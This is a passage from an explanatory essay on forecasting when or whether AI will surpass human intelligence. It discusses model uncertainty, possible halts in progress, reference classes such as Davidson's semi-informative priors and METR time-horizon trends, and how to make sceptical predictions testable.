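A forecaster may also have relied on a bad argument. This is model uncertainty, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide a formula for it. They were concerned with disasters that scientists consider extremely unlikely, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion gives the chance only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the overall chance is

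P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|¬A) · P(¬A)

Here P(X|A) is the chance of X if the argument is sound, and P(X|¬A) is the chance of X if it is flawed. Suppose the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The overall chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

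The same formula applies to AI. Suppose that, if the case for AI surpassing people is sound, the chance that it will happen is 95 percent. A reader is 70 percent confident that the case is sound, and would put the chance at 40 percent otherwise. These inputs are only illustrative. The overall chance is

0.95 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.665 + 0.12 = 0.785

Doubt about the argument lowers the chance substantially, from 95 percent to 78.5 percent, but the forecast is still more likely than not. The second term isn't zero because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Even if it were zero, the overall chance would be 66.5 percent. With the 40 percent figure, the reader's confidence in the argument would have to fall below about 18 percent before the forecast became less likely than not.

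Confident pessimists have to make the same correction. Suppose a reader is 80 percent confident in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's reasoning, and would put the chance of the outcome they assess at 20 percent if that reasoning is wrong. The overall chance is then 4.3 percent, more than ten times their estimate. Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument raises very low estimates as well as lowering very high ones.

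They suggest looking for flaws in three places: the theory behind an argument, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. In a forecast based on test scores, the theory might be that intelligence is a kind of computation, the model might be that the tests represent real work, and the calculation might be fitting a curve to the scores. If the theory has a 95 percent chance of being adequate, the model 80 percent and the calculation 92 percent, the chance that all three are adequate is about 70 percent, the figure in the example.

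Calculations deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found mistakes in about 11 percent of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. But for AI, the model is probably weaker than either the theory or the calculations. Naam, for example, objects to the benchmark trends because real work is messy, not because the arithmetic is wrong.

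A second argument for the same conclusion reduces the doubt if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 30 percent chance of being flawed, there is only a 9 percent chance that both are. If either one, when sound, justifies 95 percent confidence in the conclusion, the overall chance in the example rises to about 90 percent. But the usual arguments for AI surpassing people are not fully independent. The emulation argument and the appeal to evolution both depend on the assumption that a machine can reproduce whatever a brain does, so both fail if that is false.

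### Halts that end

Unforeseen factors can also interrupt progress. Suppose, again for illustration, that each year there is a 5 percent chance that something unexpected halts AI development. The chance of getting through 20 years without a halt is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so the chance of at least one halt is about 64 percent.

A temporary halt would only delay AI surpassing people, so the 64 percent chance of at least one halt overstates the chance that halts will prevent it. In twenty years of work there would be one halt on average, and if each halt lasted two years, the work would take about 22 years. If one halt in twenty were permanent, the yearly chance of a permanent halt would be 0.25 percent, and the chance of one within 20 years would be about 5 percent.

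Whether an unforeseen factor could prevent AI from surpassing human intelligence therefore depends on how often halts are permanent. The funding cuts of the 1970s and the pauses of 2026 slowed or stopped work only temporarily. These recoveries are limited evidence about future halts, because any field that is still active must have recovered from its past ones. Abandoned technologies provide better evidence. Airlines have not carried passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003. Like the gap in crewed Moon landings, this shows that an interruption can last for decades once the motive has gone. AI companies currently have strong commercial reasons to continue.

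### Which past cases to compare

Forecasters who want to allow for the unknown usually look at how similar cases turned out. Their estimate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases they count as similar.

Past AI forecasts are the most obvious reference class. Many early ones were too optimistic, so someone who relies on them will expect human-level AI to arrive later than people now predict. But these forecasts can't show how often predictions of it eventually come true, and most of them came from a few like-minded groups.

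Another class contains technologies for which nature provides a working example. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, and people eventually built aircraft that fly much faster than any bird. The human brain also shows that a physical object can be intelligent. Flight suggests that engineers may surpass the natural example, even by a quite different method. However, a natural example doesn't indicate how long the engineering will take. The Sun runs on nuclear fusion, but physicists have worked on fusion power since the 1950s without yet producing a commercial power station. This class is also better evidence that machines can match people than that they can surpass them, because there is no natural example of a mind far beyond the human level.

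Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to put numbers on such comparisons. His method treats the search for AGI as a series of trials, such as years of research, and starts from a guess about how likely the first trial was to succeed. Each failure lowers the chance for the next trial. In a simple version, if the first year had one chance in k, then after n years of failure the next year has one chance in k + n. The traditional choice, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is k = 2, but that implies an even chance of success in the first year, which is absurd for a project as hard as AGI. The table shows how the choice of k affects the next year's chance of success after 70 years of failure, counting from 1956.

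| Chance in the first year | Chance of success in the next 20 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 22% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% |
| 1 in 300 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Davidson's own model also allows for growth in researchers and computing power. His central estimate was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and other reasonable inputs gave anything from 1 to 18 percent. One reader, commenting on the explainer *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a first trial with a definite chance of success. Another replied that this chance and the reference classes behind it largely determine the model's result. Under *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, a commenter noted that the same starting estimate should apply to mind reading or to medicine that extends lives faster than people age. That comment fairly describes the method, which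 provides a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at the evidence about AI in particular. It can't show how much the estimate should change when a machine wins mathematics prizes.

A third reference class, the trend in AI's own test results, does account for that kind of evidence, and it suggests much earlier dates. According to the post *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, the length of task that AI can complete has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Growing from there to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, would take about 2.2 years at the faster pace and 4.7 at the slower one. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. At the faster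 pace, reaching 2,000 hours would take 2.6 years from the low end of that interval and 1.5 from the high end. Naam's data from inside companies would give a later date than any of these.

No reference class is correct in every respect, and choosing one after seeing its result proves nothing. A careful forecaster could give each class some weight and check how much the forecast changes with different weights. The forecast date for AI surpassing people changes a great deal. The three classes provide much less evidence about whether that will ever happen than about when.

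### Assumptions about limits

Uncertainty about the future can also affect planning. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute published the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017) describes one of them, the Capability Caution Principle, which is that, without a consensus, people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities."

Conn takes this to mean that it is safer to assume there are no upper limits, but the principle is weaker than that. Someone can avoid assuming that a limit exists without assuming that there is none. The lack of consensus is an equally good reason to avoid both assumptions when estimating what will happen.

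Safety planning may justify preparing for highly capable AI. Yampolskiy told Conn that experts in cryptography prepare for the worst case, and that people who prepare for maximally capable AI will still be well prepared if it turns out to be less capable. Engineers likewise design bridges for more traffic than anyone expects. The computer scientist Dan Weld accepted the Asilomar principle but worried that it would distract people from nearer problems, such as lost jobs and terrorists using AI. The principle is good advice about what to prepare for, but it isn't evidence about whether intelligence has a ceiling.

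Williams, a philosopher, draws a related distinction between the direction of AI progress and its speed and scale. He calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". He accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that no mysterious human ability is beyond machines, but he doubts that AI will soon automate its own development, quickly become superintelligent and transform the world within a few years.

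One of his reasons is that extraordinary events are rare, so a prediction of the largest and fastest transformation in history should start with a low probability. The reasoning is sound, but it applies mainly to the speed of the change and counts much less against the view that AI will surpass people over the next two centuries. Williams concedes that no sceptical argument he knows of is decisive. He thinks these arguments show at most that progress will be slower, more uneven and less powerful than enthusiasts expect, and he says the strongest of them are not objections to its direction.

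Unforeseen factors are a reason to doubt any forecast that AI will surpass human intelligence by a precise date or through smooth progress. They also leave some chance that AI will never surpass it. The size of that chance depends on the evidence for a permanent obstacle, and the mere possibility of one isn't enough to determine it.

### When an appeal to the unknown is testable

The claim that something unknown will stop AI is empty if no result could count against it. A proponent could treat any slowdown as evidence of the unknown factor and, if progress continues, say that the factor has yet to appear. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for a version of a vague claim that could turn out to be false. From Lucas's argument about Gödel's theorem, for example, they extract the weaker but testable prediction that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI.

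A prediction about unforeseen factors can be testable even if nobody can name them. A builder whose past projects cost a fifth more than planned can add a fifth to the next budget without knowing what will go wrong. Similarly, a sceptic could predict, without giving a reason, that AI progress over the next five years will be half as fast as the trend implies. If the trend continued, the sceptic would be wrong.

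It is better still to name a cause and say when its effects should appear. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. If it reaches that share and growth doesn't slow, the explanation is wrong. A sceptic who expects a ceiling could likewise name a group of tasks, a level that AI will not exceed on them, and a date for checking.

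Sceptics who predict an imminent halt to AI progress also have a track record. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of finding it implausible, at each stage since 2019, that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. Pinker says his view is instead that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. If Alexander is right, the argument from failed forecasts also counts against Pinker. Someone who distrusts predictions of superintelligence because earlier ones failed should also distrust predictions of an imminent halt, since many of those have failed too.

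Enthusiasts can make empty claims in the same way. If the prediction that AI will eventually surpass people has no date, no delay can refute it. In 2126 its defenders could still say that unforeseen factors had only slowed progress.
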